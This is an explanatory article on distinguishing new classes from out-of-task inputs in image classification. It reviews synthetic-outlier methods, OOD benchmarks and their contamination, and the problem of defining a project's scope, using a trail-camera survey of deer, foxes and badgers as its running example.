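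If the reserve used generated badgers to supply the missing badger entries in its confusion matrix, differences between generated and real pictures could bias its estimate of the badger share. In the earlier example, the extended classifier recognised 80% of real badgers, which made up 20% of the month's animals. Suppose it recognised 95% of the generated badgers because they were clearer, with the errors split between deer and foxes as before. The corrected badger share would then be 16.5% instead of the true 20%.

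### What the experiments support

The experiments give better evidence than the theorems. Fan and colleagues compared six ways of generating images on nine datasets and measured how far each set of generated images was from the known-class images. On all nine datasets, accuracy on new classes was higher when the generated images were closer to the known classes. They did not report the distance from the generated images to real images of the new classes, which Theorem 1 is supposed to bound.

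The results for EuroSAT suggest that much of the benefit comes from matching the style of the images.

| Version | Accuracy on new EuroSAT classes |
| --- | --- |
| PromptSRC, no generated pictures | 73.9% |
| Full method | 87.9% |
| Wrong broader categories in the tree | 86.5% |
| Least similar sibling instead of the closest | 80.5% |
| New class suggested by a language model, no tree | 65.3% |
| "A photo of a [name]" instead of the captions | 71.7% |
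| Generated pictures without the alignment losses | 64.1% |

The method kept 12.6 of its 14 points of improvement when given the wrong broader categories. Replacing the captions with a plain prompt removed all the improvement, probably because "a photo of a forest" tends to produce a view from the ground instead of from a satellite. The choice of class still seems to matter, since skipping the tree brought accuracy below PromptSRC. It is odd that this lowered accuracy so much more than using the wrong categories did. A version that generated only known classes would help separate the effects of style and class, but the paper's ablations don't include one.

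Training on generated images can also lower accuracy on new classes. Without the alignment losses, accuracy on these classes was below PromptSRC's on all eight datasets tested and below that of CLIP without fine-tuning on seven.

Some of the gain on EuroSAT may come from tuning. The paper reports tests of six settings on that dataset, and the chosen value gave the best new-class accuracy in each. In one test, going from one generated sibling per known class to 20 lowered accuracy from 87.9% to 85.8%, which fits poorly with the claim that more generated classes tighten the bound.

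In these tests, the new classes are close relatives of the known ones, such as other flowers or other aircraft. The method should do worse on distant classes because it generates only siblings of the known classes. From "deer" and "fox" it might generate elk and jackals, but never a car. The closest available test of this trained the model on ImageNet and applied it to ten other datasets. Average accuracy rose from 65.8% to 67.7%, but without EuroSAT the average gain was only about one point. Even this is an imperfect test of distant classes, because ImageNet already contains many pets, foods and vehicles.

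Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't yet handle truly unknown classes, such as newly invented cartoon characters. They plan to retrieve information about such classes from outside sources.

### Pictures of things to reject

The opposite use is older. Chen, Deng and colleagues note in *FodFoM* (2024) that earlier methods trained detectors with fake outlier images from generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator that is unstable to train. For text classification, Xu, Ren and Jia (*Contrastive Novelty-Augmented Learning*, 2022) prompted a language model to list new classes related to the task and then write examples of each. They trained a classifier to be less confident on these examples than on its real training data. Their method, CoNAL, improved AUROC by an average of 5.5% over earlier methods on four datasets, without reducing accuracy on the known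 classes.

Chen and colleagues' method, FodFoM, uses newer image and language models to make two kinds of fake outlier from the labelled training images.

For the first kind, a captioning model describes each image, and the method puts the class name in front of the caption. CLIP's text encoder embeds the result. Within each class, the method selects the 20% or 30% of embeddings that are least similar to the class average $\mu$, and pushes each one slightly further out:

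$$t' = t + \gamma\, \frac{t - \mu}{\lVert t - \mu \rVert}$$

Stable Diffusion then generates an image from $t'$. For "brambling", a small finch, the image is meant to show something that resembles a brambling but isn't one.

The step $\gamma$ is at most 0.00009 on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. If the embeddings have a length of about one, this changes them by less than 0.01%. The caption also still names the known class, so some of these "outliers" probably show actual bramblings. Most of the difference from ordinary training images may come from the unusual captions and the use of synthetic images rather than from the step.

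For the second kind, the method uses an object detector to find the known object and then blurs it, leaving mostly background. It skips images where the object fills at least half of the frame. The classifier then trains on all the fake images as one extra class. An additional contrastive loss groups the features of each class and separates them from those of other classes. The table shows FPR95 for different combinations of fake images.

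| Training images added | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 63.1% | 44.1% |
| Blurred backgrounds | 53.3% | 35.5% |
| Generated pictures | 40.9% | 36.3% |
| Both | 35.3% | 35.0% |
| Both, with the contrastive loss | 33.2% | 33.4% |

Generated images helped much more than blurring on CIFAR-100, but blurring alone did slightly better on ImageNet-100. The full method was only slightly ahead on ImageNet-100, where the best earlier detector had an FPR95 of 34.8%. On NINCO, a harder collection whose creators removed images containing known ImageNet classes, FodFoM's FPR95 was 58.0%, against 61.8% for the best competitor listed.

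Blurred backgrounds could help the reserve reject frames without an animal. But the classifier might also learn to treat blur as a sign of an outlier and wrongly flag foxes photographed in fog.

### Images near the boundary

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, edit real photographs instead of generating new ones from captions. Their method, SynOOD, builds on NegLabel, the detector that compares images with the names of the known classes and thousands of negative labels.

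1. A generative vision-language model lists what an image contains besides its main object. For a panda, this might be bamboo, leaves and a railing.
2. An image-editing model repaints the photograph using those words as the prompt, while keeping much of its layout and colour.
3. A conventional classifier scores the result with an OOD score. The method uses the gradient of this score to adjust the noise from which the editing model starts, and repeats the process three times.
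4. CLIP pairs each finished image with a negative label.
5. The method trains a small layer on top of CLIP's image encoder to strengthen these pairings. Separately, it moves the text embeddings of about half of the negative labels closer to the synthetic images.

In the description of step 3, the panda gradually gives way to its surroundings. But minimising the loss as printed would increase the classifier's evidence for the known classes. Either the sign is a misprint, or the gradient moves the image back towards the known classes while the prompt moves it away. The second process could also produce images near the boundary.

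The table compares FPR95 with ImageNet's 1,000 classes as the known list.

| Method | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NegLabel | 1.9% | 20.5% | 35.6% | 43.6% | 25.4% |
| Conjugated Semantic Pool | 1.5% | 13.7% | 29.3% | 25.5% | 17.5% |
| AdaNeg | 0.6% | 9.5% | 34.3% | 31.3% | 18.9% |
| SynOOD | 1.6% | 20.5% | 12.1% | 22.9% | 14.3% |

SynOOD's headline improvement of 11.13 points in FPR95 is relative to NegLabel. Its lead over the Conjugated Semantic Pool, which adds phrases such as "striped creature", is 3.2 points. Its average AUROC was 0.970, only slightly above AdaNeg's 0.967. Nearly all of the improvement over NegLabel comes from Places and Textures. FPR95 fell by 23 points on Places but barely changed on SUN, which is hard to explain because both are collections of scenes.

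Editing real photographs worked better than generating pictures directly from the negative labels, with an average FPR95 of 14.3% compared with 21.9%.

SynOOD's images were meant to help with near OOD inputs, which resemble known classes, but they helped more with far ones. On one benchmark, SynOOD lowered NegLabel's FPR95 from 25.7% to 17.1% on far inputs, but only from 74.7% to 71.7% on near ones. Its near AUROC was 0.776, while the best detector trained on all of ImageNet reached 0.822. The synthetic images suggest a reason. In the examples Li and colleagues show, lipsticks become flowers and an hourglass becomes sky and vines, so the results keep the look of the original photograph but don't show a similar class. Edited fox photographs might therefore teach a detector to reject snow and bushes, but not teach it much about similar animals such as badgers.

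### The same picture as a class and as an outlier

Tench is a known class in both *Beyond the Seen* and SynOOD. *Beyond the Seen* generates a salmon from it to help CLIP recognise new classes, while SynOOD turns a tench photograph into an example to reject. SynOOD's example is not a salmon, but a generated salmon could serve the same purpose because it resembles a known class without belonging to it, as FodFoM's outliers are meant to. CoNAL already uses examples of related new classes in this way, and some detectors use language models to suggest names of look-alike classes without generating images of them.

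The two uses also train the model in opposite directions. The alignment loss in *Beyond the Seen* makes CLIP's predictions on salmon more like its predictions on known fish, whereas training with FodFoM's extra class would penalise a classifier for giving salmon the same predictions as known fish. A model trained with the alignment loss could be better at naming salmon but worse at detecting that salmon was not one of its original classes.

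Benchmark designers choose in advance which behaviour counts as correct. Fan and colleagues split a flower dataset in half and score the model on recognising the unlisted flowers, whereas an OOD benchmark with the same split would score it on rejecting them.

Keeping a separate name for each generated class avoids part of the conflict, because the reserve can later move "badger" from the negative labels to the known list. With FodFoM's single extra class, synthetic badgers and empty backgrounds would share one reject label, so the reserve would have to retrain the classifier before it could count badgers.

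An image generator can't be used to determine whether a class should be counted or discarded. A prompt for an angler holding a salmon produces the same kind of picture for a survey of all the fish in a river, which should count salmon, and for a study of tench alone, which should discard them.

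## Telling a new class of the task from an input outside it

Suppose two projects share a set of trail cameras, a copy of CLIP, labelled photographs of deer and foxes, and a month of unlabelled photographs that include badgers and cars. One project surveys all wild mammals. The other studies how foxes affect deer and needs records of only those two species. A badger is therefore a new class for the survey but outside the task of the fox study.

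A detector that uses only this shared material must treat a badger photograph the same way in both projects. Let $a$ be the probability that it accepts the photograph. It errs with probability $1-a$ in the survey and $a$ in the fox study, so the two error rates add up to 1. If it is right about 95% of badger photographs in one project, it is wrong about 95% of them in the other. Giving both projects more photographs or a stronger model would not change this.

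There was a similar obstacle to estimating the share of an unlabelled class, but an assumption about the images, such as that some come only from deer, could remove it. No such assumption helps here, because the facts about the images are the same in every project. The projects differ only in what people want to record, so someone has to supply that information separately.

### Similarity as a substitute for scope

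A natural reply is that the new classes worth counting usually resemble the known ones. A badger looks more like a fox than a car does, so a detector could accept anything close enough to deer or foxes. Here are some invented similarities:

| Photograph | Similarity to the closest known class | Wanted in the mammal survey? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Toy fox left on the path | 0.88 | No |
| Badger | 0.74 | Yes |
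| Bat in flight | 0.45 | Yes |
| Car | 0.40 | No |

No similarity threshold can accept the bat or the badger while rejecting the toy. A threshold can still reject the car, which may be enough at a site where cars are the main nuisance. It is less useful for the fox study, where a badger could easily score higher than a real fox in heavy snow.

Similarity also depends on the features a model has learned. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect dogs by their distance from those classes in the network's feature space. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because training had not required the network to learn what separates a dog from a cat.

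Networks trained on ImageNet learn more features, but a detector still has to select the relevant ones. When Li and colleagues used the OOD images to help choose a smaller set of feature directions, AUROC rose by over 10 percentage points on average. However, the directions that worked for one OOD collection made detection worse on two others. The right weighting therefore depends on which images the reserve wants to reject. The texture of fur might separate a fox from a toy, while overall shape separates an animal from a car.

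Even a perfect description of the known images is not enough to determine the best detector, which also depends on the OOD inputs. In another example from the paper, known inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector that scores each input by its true density under the known curve gets an AUROC of 0.855. Treating smaller numbers as more likely to be known gives 0.921, the best possible value. But if the OOD inputs were centred on −2 instead, that rule would get 0.079.

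Uncertainty about the label is no better a substitute. An ImageNet photograph that shows several objects from the class list can make a classifier's prediction uncertain, even though the image is clearly in-distribution. The uncertainty-based detectors that Li and colleagues tested separated such photographs from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

These criticisms apply most directly to models that learn only from the known classes. A detector that compares an image with the names "fox" and "badger" has information that the airplane-cat-truck network lacked, so it is much better at determining whether a badger is on the list. It still has no information about whether badgers belong in the project.

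### Limits from learning theory

Some difficulties remain even if everyone agrees that any input outside the known classes is out-of-distribution. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues asked whether an algorithm that sees only examples of known classes is guaranteed to learn to reject other inputs. They extended the work in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024).

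Let $A(S)$ be the classifier that algorithm $A$ produces from a training set $S$ of $n$ known-class examples. Let $R^{\text{in}}$ be a classifier's average loss on known images and $R^{\text{out}}$ its average loss on OOD images. The strong form of their definition combines the two as $R^{\alpha} = (1-\alpha)R^{\text{in}} + \alpha R^{\text{out}}$ and requires

$$\mathbb{E}_S\left[R^{\alpha}(A(S)) - \inf_{h} R^{\alpha}(h)\right] \le \epsilon(n) \quad \text{for every } \alpha \in [0,1],$$

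where $h$ ranges over the classifiers the algorithm could choose and $\epsilon(n)$ shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. The bound must hold for every combination of known and OOD distributions under consideration.

Overlap between known and OOD images can make this impossible. Suppose a blurred shape at dusk could be a fox, which is a known class, or a badger, which is not. The best answer is "fox" if only known images count ($\alpha = 0$), but rejection if only OOD images count ($\alpha = 1$). The algorithm has to choose one classifier without knowing $\alpha$, and more photographs of deer and foxes do not resolve the conflict.

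Even complete separation of the two groups is not always enough. For classifiers built from fully connected neural networks, Fang and colleagues prove that detection is learnable in the non-overlapping case if and only if the set of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are more than $10^{362{,}000}$ possible 224 × 224 colour images, so a guarantee that applies once the training set is large enough has little practical value.

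More encouragingly, Fang and colleagues find that detection is learnable for images when the OOD images differ clearly from the known ones in both label and style. They conclude that we shouldn't expect one algorithm to work everywhere. That fits the experience with badgers and cars, where the car is the easier case.

The theorems also assume that the training set is a random sample of everything in-distribution. The mammal survey breaks this assumption because badgers belong to it but are missing from its training data. The theorems therefore address whether an input belongs to a listed class, but not whether an unlisted input falls within the survey's scope.

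### Competing definitions of in-distribution

Researchers distinguish new classes from inputs outside the task in several ways. The list-based definition leaves the choice of classes to the user. Miyai and colleagues also mention an older definition, under which OOD detection finds samples that a model cannot generalise to or that its users do not want it to generalise to. The second part of that definition is close to a test of scope, but someone has to specify what the users want.

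Adaloglou and colleagues, who developed ClusterMine, distinguish the names on the list from the categories present in the data. They argue that large label sets can be incomplete, unreliable or arbitrary. A folder labelled "deer" may include pictures with a magpie on the deer's back, and a list containing only "deer" omits the magpie. Defining the classes by what is present in the data suits a collection whose contents all belong to the task, but not a month of unfiltered camera images that includes cars.

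A third approach considers whether the model's training covered an object's meaning well enough. *OODBench* takes this approach, arguing that a model with an open vocabulary has no finite set of categories for an object to fall outside. The approach is practical because it concerns the inputs on which the model is likely to fail.

The table applies each definition to three examples, including a shrew species that scientists have only just described and named.

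| Definition of in-distribution | Badger | Car | New shrew |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On the list "deer, fox" | No | No | No |
| Present in the old labelled photographs | No | No | No |
| Present in the new month's photographs | Yes | Yes | If photographed |
| Covered by the model's pre-training | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Within the mammal survey | Yes | No | Yes |

Only the definition in the last row separates the badger from the car. The rest are useful for other questions, such as whether a classifier has an appropriate label or whether CLIP will recognise a name.

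### Names missing from pre-training

A separate problem is that CLIP may not be able to match the shrew's picture to its name. Chen, Huang and colleagues, in *Reproducible Vision-Language Models Meet Concepts Out of Pre-Training*, built the LAION-Beyond benchmark to study such cases. They used OpenCLIP, a reproduction of CLIP trained on the public LAION collections, because its training captions can be searched.

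The benchmark has 106,052 images of 674 concepts whose names do not occur in the captions of LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million image–text pairs. For comparison, it also has 51,330 images of 324 concepts whose names do occur there. Both groups cover the same nine subjects, including animals, plants, food, clothing and Pokémon.

The image encoder separated the missing concepts fairly well. When the researchers clustered its embeddings without using names, accuracy averaged 63.1% for the missing concepts and about 67% for the others (the paper reports 68.15%, but its nine subject scores average 67.4%). For animals, accuracy was low in both groups, at 37.3% and 40.3%.

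However, Chen and colleagues report a large drop in accuracy when the model trained on LAION-400M had to match images of the missing concepts to their names. They attribute the drop to the text encoder, which never learned to connect those words with pictures.

They also report a "class-balanced" comparison in which the gap is smaller, but at least part of the reduction comes from the formula, which multiplies each group's accuracy by the group's share of all the classes. If both groups scored 50%, the formula would give 16.2% for the 324 familiar concepts and 33.8% for the 674 missing ones. The ordinary accuracies are therefore a better measure of the gap.

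The effect of a larger training set is unclear. Chen and colleagues conclude that more data doesn't reliably fix the mismatch if the concepts remain absent. But they also write that the model did better on missing concepts than on familiar ones in the version of the benchmark for the five-billion-pair collection.

The benchmark establishes only that a name is absent, so LAION could still contain pictures of the thing. Photographs of an unusual shrew captioned "small brown animal", for example, might help the image encoder without teaching the text encoder the name. At the reserve, clustering could then find a group of shrews that no candidate name would detect. To add a missing name, Chen and colleagues learn a new embedding for it and leave the rest of the model unchanged. They learn the embedding either from a few captioned examples or by matching clusters of images to a list of names.

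Pre-training exposure therefore helps predict which tools will work, but it doesn't determine whether a class belongs to the task, since a newly released car would pose the same problem as the shrew.

### What the benchmarks count as errors

Most ImageNet benchmarks treat every image in certain collections as OOD. For *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein inspected 400 random images from each of twelve such collections. They looked for objects from any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, including in the background, and did not count unclear images.

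| Supposed OOD collection | Images that contain an ImageNet class |
| --- | --- |
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, hard part | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of the overlap comes from the labels, since Places has a class called "hayfield" and ImageNet has one called "hay". Other overlap is incidental, such as a plane in a picture of the sky. With 400 images, the margin of error for Places is about 5 percentage points.

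This changes what a good score on Places means. A perfect detector, with its threshold set to accept 95% of ImageNet objects, would accept about 0.595 × 95% = 57% of the Places images, and the benchmark would count this as an FPR95 of 57%, a poor score. NegLabel's published figure is 35.6% and SynOOD's is 12.1%. To reach 12.1%, a detector must reject at least 80% of the Places images that contain an ImageNet class.

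Such a detector may still be behaving sensibly if it judges the scene as a whole and ignores small objects. But that is a different task from finding images that contain no listed object. At the reserve, a detector that judges the whole scene may discard an image of a deer standing behind a parked car.

Contaminated collections can also penalise a stronger model. In one example from *In or Out?*, a photograph of a flying fox has oranges in the background. A vision transformer recognises the oranges, which are an ImageNet class, and the benchmark counts this as a false alarm. A weaker network guesses "squirrel monkey" with low confidence and gets credit for rejecting the image. In the Species collection, over 85% of the images that one strong detector supposedly got wrong contained an ImageNet object.

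The researchers then built NINCO, a collection of 5,879 images in 64 classes, and checked every image themselves. They excluded the Sumatran orangutan because ImageNet's "orangutan" class could include it, but treated the northern elephant seal as OOD because it is not a sea lion. NINCO is a much cleaner test of whether an image belongs to an ImageNet class. However, people running a marine-mammal survey that started with sea lions would want a model to accept the elephant seal, which would be scored as a mistake on NINCO.

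### Measuring distance instead of drawing a line

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compare the OOD boundary to the puzzle of how many grains of sand one can take from a heap before it stops being a heap. A benchmark might count an "African bush elephant" as OOD because its list of known classes has "African elephant" instead. They propose measuring how far each image has shifted rather than deciding whether it is OOD.

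Their benchmark, IS-OOD, takes test images from the larger ImageNet-21K collection and measures two kinds of distance from ImageNet.

1. They write pairs of texts that differ only in content or only in style.
2. From these texts, they learn a rotation of CLIP's embedding space that puts content in one half of the vector and style in the other.
3. They apply the same rotation to images. An image's semantic shift is the distance from its content half to that of the nearest ImageNet image. Its covariate shift is the same distance for the style half.
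4. They divide each distance into eight levels, which gives up to 64 groups of test images.

They then tested detectors that use a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. For the detector based on the largest softmax probability, AUROC rose by about 5.6 points with each level of semantic shift, or nearly 40 points from the lowest level to the highest. An average over all levels would therefore depend mostly on how many distant images the test set included.

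Grading the shift makes evaluation more informative, but the distance is still a measure of similarity. A badger would probably get a lower level than a car in both the mammal survey and the fox study. Someone would have to choose a cut-off for each project, and the toy fox shows that there may be no right one. The distances also come from CLIP's embeddings, so any confusion in those embeddings affects the levels.

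### OODBench: familiar objects that are hard to see

OODBench uses "OOD" in yet another sense, to mean common objects, such as cars and pedestrians, that appear in an unusual form or play only a minor part in the scene. It tests generative models with questions about these objects, using images from two general photo collections and two driving datasets.

To find difficult cases, CLIP and BLIP-2 each score how well an image matches the name of an object. A model flags an image-name pair if the score is below 0.05 or another name scores higher. Pairs flagged by both models go into the hard set, and pairs flagged by only one go into the easier set. The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions, 18,000 of them hard. For each object, the model being tested has to answer both "Does this image contain it?" and the opposite question, so a model that always answers yes scores 50%.

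| Model | Ordinary pairs | Easier OOD pairs | Hard OOD pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 73.4% | 65.1% |
| Gemini | 91.1% | 71.8% | 63.5% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 90.7% | 73.0% | 66.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 8B | 84.8% | 64.5% | 63.2% |

Asking the models to reason step by step had mixed effects. Gemini's accuracy on hard pairs rose to 73.5%, while GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 92.0% to 78.1%. The benchmark appeared in February 2026 but tested models that newer ones have since replaced, so the size of the drop may be out of date.

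The OODBench results are useful as a warning that recognition errors depend on how an object appears, but they don't show how well a model detects new classes. A typical hard case in the benchmark would be a fox half hidden behind a log, which belongs in the counts of both the mammal survey and the fox study. A filter that rejected everything OODBench labels OOD would lose some of the animals the projects most need help finding.

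### Open-vocabulary detection

In open-vocabulary OOD detection, the user can supply a different list of classes with each request, and the detector has to judge the image against that list. Adaloglou and colleagues note that choosing the in-distribution classes at test time remains relatively unexplored, because earlier methods use the list that comes with the benchmark.

Harder test sets alone don't fill this gap. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduced ImageNet-X because scores on the usual benchmarks had become too high to separate recent methods. Its semantic shifts are harder to detect, which makes it useful for comparing how well detectors tell whether an input belongs to a listed class.

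A direct test of scope would give a detector the same badger images twice, once with instructions describing the mammal survey's scope and once with instructions describing the fox study's. If the detector accepted 90% of the badgers in the first case and 20% in the second, its average accuracy would be 85%. A detector whose output didn't depend on the instructions would always average 50%, however good its image features were.

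### Changes of style

Papers also disagree on whether a detector should flag known classes that look different. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Detecting Covariate Shifts with Vision-Language Foundation Models*, want it to, because classifiers often perform much worse on such images. They built ImageNet-CS from six datasets that show ImageNet classes under covariate shift. They report that CLIP, without any training for the task, detected the shifts better than traditional supervised methods.

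Full-spectrum evaluation, by contrast, treats a known class in a changed style as known, so the detector should reject only new classes. It should therefore accept a snowy fox that it should flag under Heng and Soh's approach. The paper that introduced ImageNet-X also includes a full-spectrum version, ImageNet-FS-X.

Each approach can be right, depending on the decision. In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) name both unknown objects and changed lighting as threats to reliable operation. At the reserve, a fox in snow should still count as a fox. But if half of the month's pictures show snow, the reserve's old confusion matrix may be wrong. The staff could accept the individual photographs and also label a new sample because the style has changed.

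A single score can detect both a change in conditions and a new class only if known classes in unusual conditions score between ordinary images and the new class. Suppose ordinary foxes score 0.9, snowy foxes 0.6 and badgers, the new class, 0.3. A threshold of 0.75 separates ordinary foxes from the other images, and a threshold of 0.45 separates badgers from all foxes. If snowy foxes and badgers both score 0.6, no threshold can separate them.

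Experiments suggest this kind of confusion is common. Long and colleagues generated images with more extreme styles, such as paper cut-outs. On these images, a detector based on feature distance responded to style about as strongly as to content, with its AUROC rising by 2.9 points per level of covariate shift and 2.7 points per level of semantic shift.

Training a classifier to flag unfamiliar images can also make it less accurate on changed images of known classes. Li and colleagues trained one network normally on CIFAR-10 and another with outlier exposure, which trains the network to give low-confidence predictions on unrelated images. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of the new-class tests but lowered accuracy on known classes under covariate shift by over 10%. They argue that before choosing a method, developers should decide whether they want a model to classify changed images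 or flag them.

### Putting the scope into words

The simplest way to supply the missing information is to write down the survey's scope, which might be "live wild mammals, including species not on the list, but not people, pets, livestock, toys or pictures of animals". A generative model could then use this description to label each photograph "inside", "outside" or "unsure".

Alternatively, one model could name the animal and another could check the name against the scope. This would tolerate many naming errors. If the first model labels a badger a skunk, a raccoon or a polecat, the name is still that of a wild mammal. But if it labels a toy fox "fox", the second model can't detect from the name that the fox is a toy. It would be safer to check the photograph itself against the scope.

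Researchers have tested how well models name unlisted classes and compare names, but in those tests they did not give a model a written description of the task's scope and measure its errors on both new classes and inputs outside the task. The results therefore provide little evidence about how well the full procedure would work.

A class hierarchy is more predictable than a written description. In WordNet, the closest category that deer and foxes share is placental mammals, which includes badgers but also dogs, cattle and people, so the survey would have to exclude some branches. The fox study would use the same hierarchy but include only the two original classes, so researchers can express a scope with the hierarchy but have to choose it themselves.

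Fan and colleagues used a hierarchy to generate related classes but did not test it as a way to define scope. WordNet's hierarchy also has gaps. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that it places "police dog" neither above nor below the other dog classes, although the pictures in that class mostly show German shepherds. A rule based on the hierarchy could therefore treat the same dog differently depending on its label.

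Listing unwanted inputs, such as cars, as classes to discard works well for a fixed camera because the same inputs tend to return. Li and colleagues tested a single "anything else" class on a network that had to recognise keyboards and porcupines. When the examples for that class were cups and skyscrapers, the network learned to reject bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice. Accepting the hamsters would have been correct if the task were a survey of rodents.

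### Separate scores and human review

The reserve needs to know whether an image fits a known class and whether it belongs to the survey. Answering these questions separately gives four outcomes.

| | Inside the survey | Outside the survey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fits a known class | Fox: count it | Toy fox: discard it |
| Fits no known class | Badger: propose a new class | Car: discard it |

A detector with one score has to rank all four on a single scale. Adding several novelty scores together would not solve this. Li and colleagues added a score based on feature distance to one based on uncertainty, and the sum did not consistently beat either score alone. Both scores measure how unusual an image is, so neither shows whether the image is within the task's scope. A separate score for scope has to come from a description, a hierarchy or a person.

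The reserve should also measure the two kinds of error separately, using labelled samples of badgers and cars.

Human review is the remedy with the most direct evidence, but that evidence is about naming images. In the tests by Sreenivas and Biswas, a person named selected images but did not say whether each new class belonged to the task. Adding that judgment would take little extra work for someone already looking at the image.

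People will not always agree on the answer. Bitterwolf and colleagues used written definitions of every class when they looked for ImageNet classes in Places, but still found up to 6.7% of the images unclear. A survey of wild mammals will also have unclear cases, such as a feral cat or a dead fox. The reserve can decide these cases once, add the decisions to the written scope and apply them to later photographs.

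If the reserve reviews groups instead of single images, the reviewer still has to look at enough pictures from each group. If 10% of a "badger" group were dogs, five random pictures would have a 41% chance of including a dog, and twenty would have an 88% chance.
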